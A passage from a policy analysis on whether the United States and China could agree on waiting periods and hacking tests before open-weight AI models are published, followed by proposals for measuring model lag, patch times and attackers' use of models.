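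### Could the United States and China agree?

China and the United States both have some reason to want a waiting period. Criminals can use Kimi against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as American ones. Moonshot's stated principle and Z.ai's two-week test show that leading Chinese developers already accept some responsibility for what they publish. China's draft export rules cover models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi, but would grant automatic licences to companies that publish their weights. Beijing could make a hacking test and a waiting period conditions of that licence.

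Such an agreement would be easier to check than earlier ones. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the promise, and outsiders could rarely prove who was behind an attack. By contrast, anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights. A government could still claim that an early release was a leak, like that of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, so the agreement would also need to cover developers' security.

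The commercial terms are the main difficulty. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, and a three-month delay would have made that about 155 days. Chinese developers would give up much of what attracts customers, while closed American developers would give up nothing. Beijing would probably want something in return, most likely access to advanced chips. The Trump administration would find that hard to grant, since it has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and several Chinese companies of distilling American models.

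A broad agreement therefore looks unlikely soon. The two governments might agree on something smaller, such as a common hacking test and a promise to warn each other before a company publishes a model that passes it. That would put little burden on developers and give defenders in both countries some notice.

### What researchers should measure

AISI's comparisons are the best guide to the lag, but they need more attempts per model and networks with active defenders. If AISI gave each model 100 attempts instead of ten, the uncertainty range around a 30% success rate would narrow to roughly 21 to 40%. AISI could also test how much money and skill it would take to restore the abilities that Moonshot removed. Removing training data would hardly be worth requiring by law if restoring those abilities cost a few hundred dollars, but it could keep them from most criminals if restoring them cost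 millions.

Governments also need to know how long it now takes to patch different kinds of software, from the discovery of a flaw to the installation of the fix. Project Glasswing's records could supply many of these dates. A five-month restriction makes sense for software that most owners patch within four months, but very little if most take a year.

Researchers could study the order's effect on customers fairly easily by comparing how much foreign and American companies used Chinese models before and after June. Both groups faced the same prices, but only the foreign companies had to worry about another order aimed at them, so a larger shift toward Chinese models among them would be good evidence that the order caused it.

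Investigators could learn the most from the age of the models attackers use. If most criminals were using models a year older than the best open one, neither a limit on closed models nor a waiting period for open ones would affect them for a long time, and governments would do better to spend the money on software updates. If criminals instead switched to each new open model within days, each month its release was delayed would give defenders another month to prepare.
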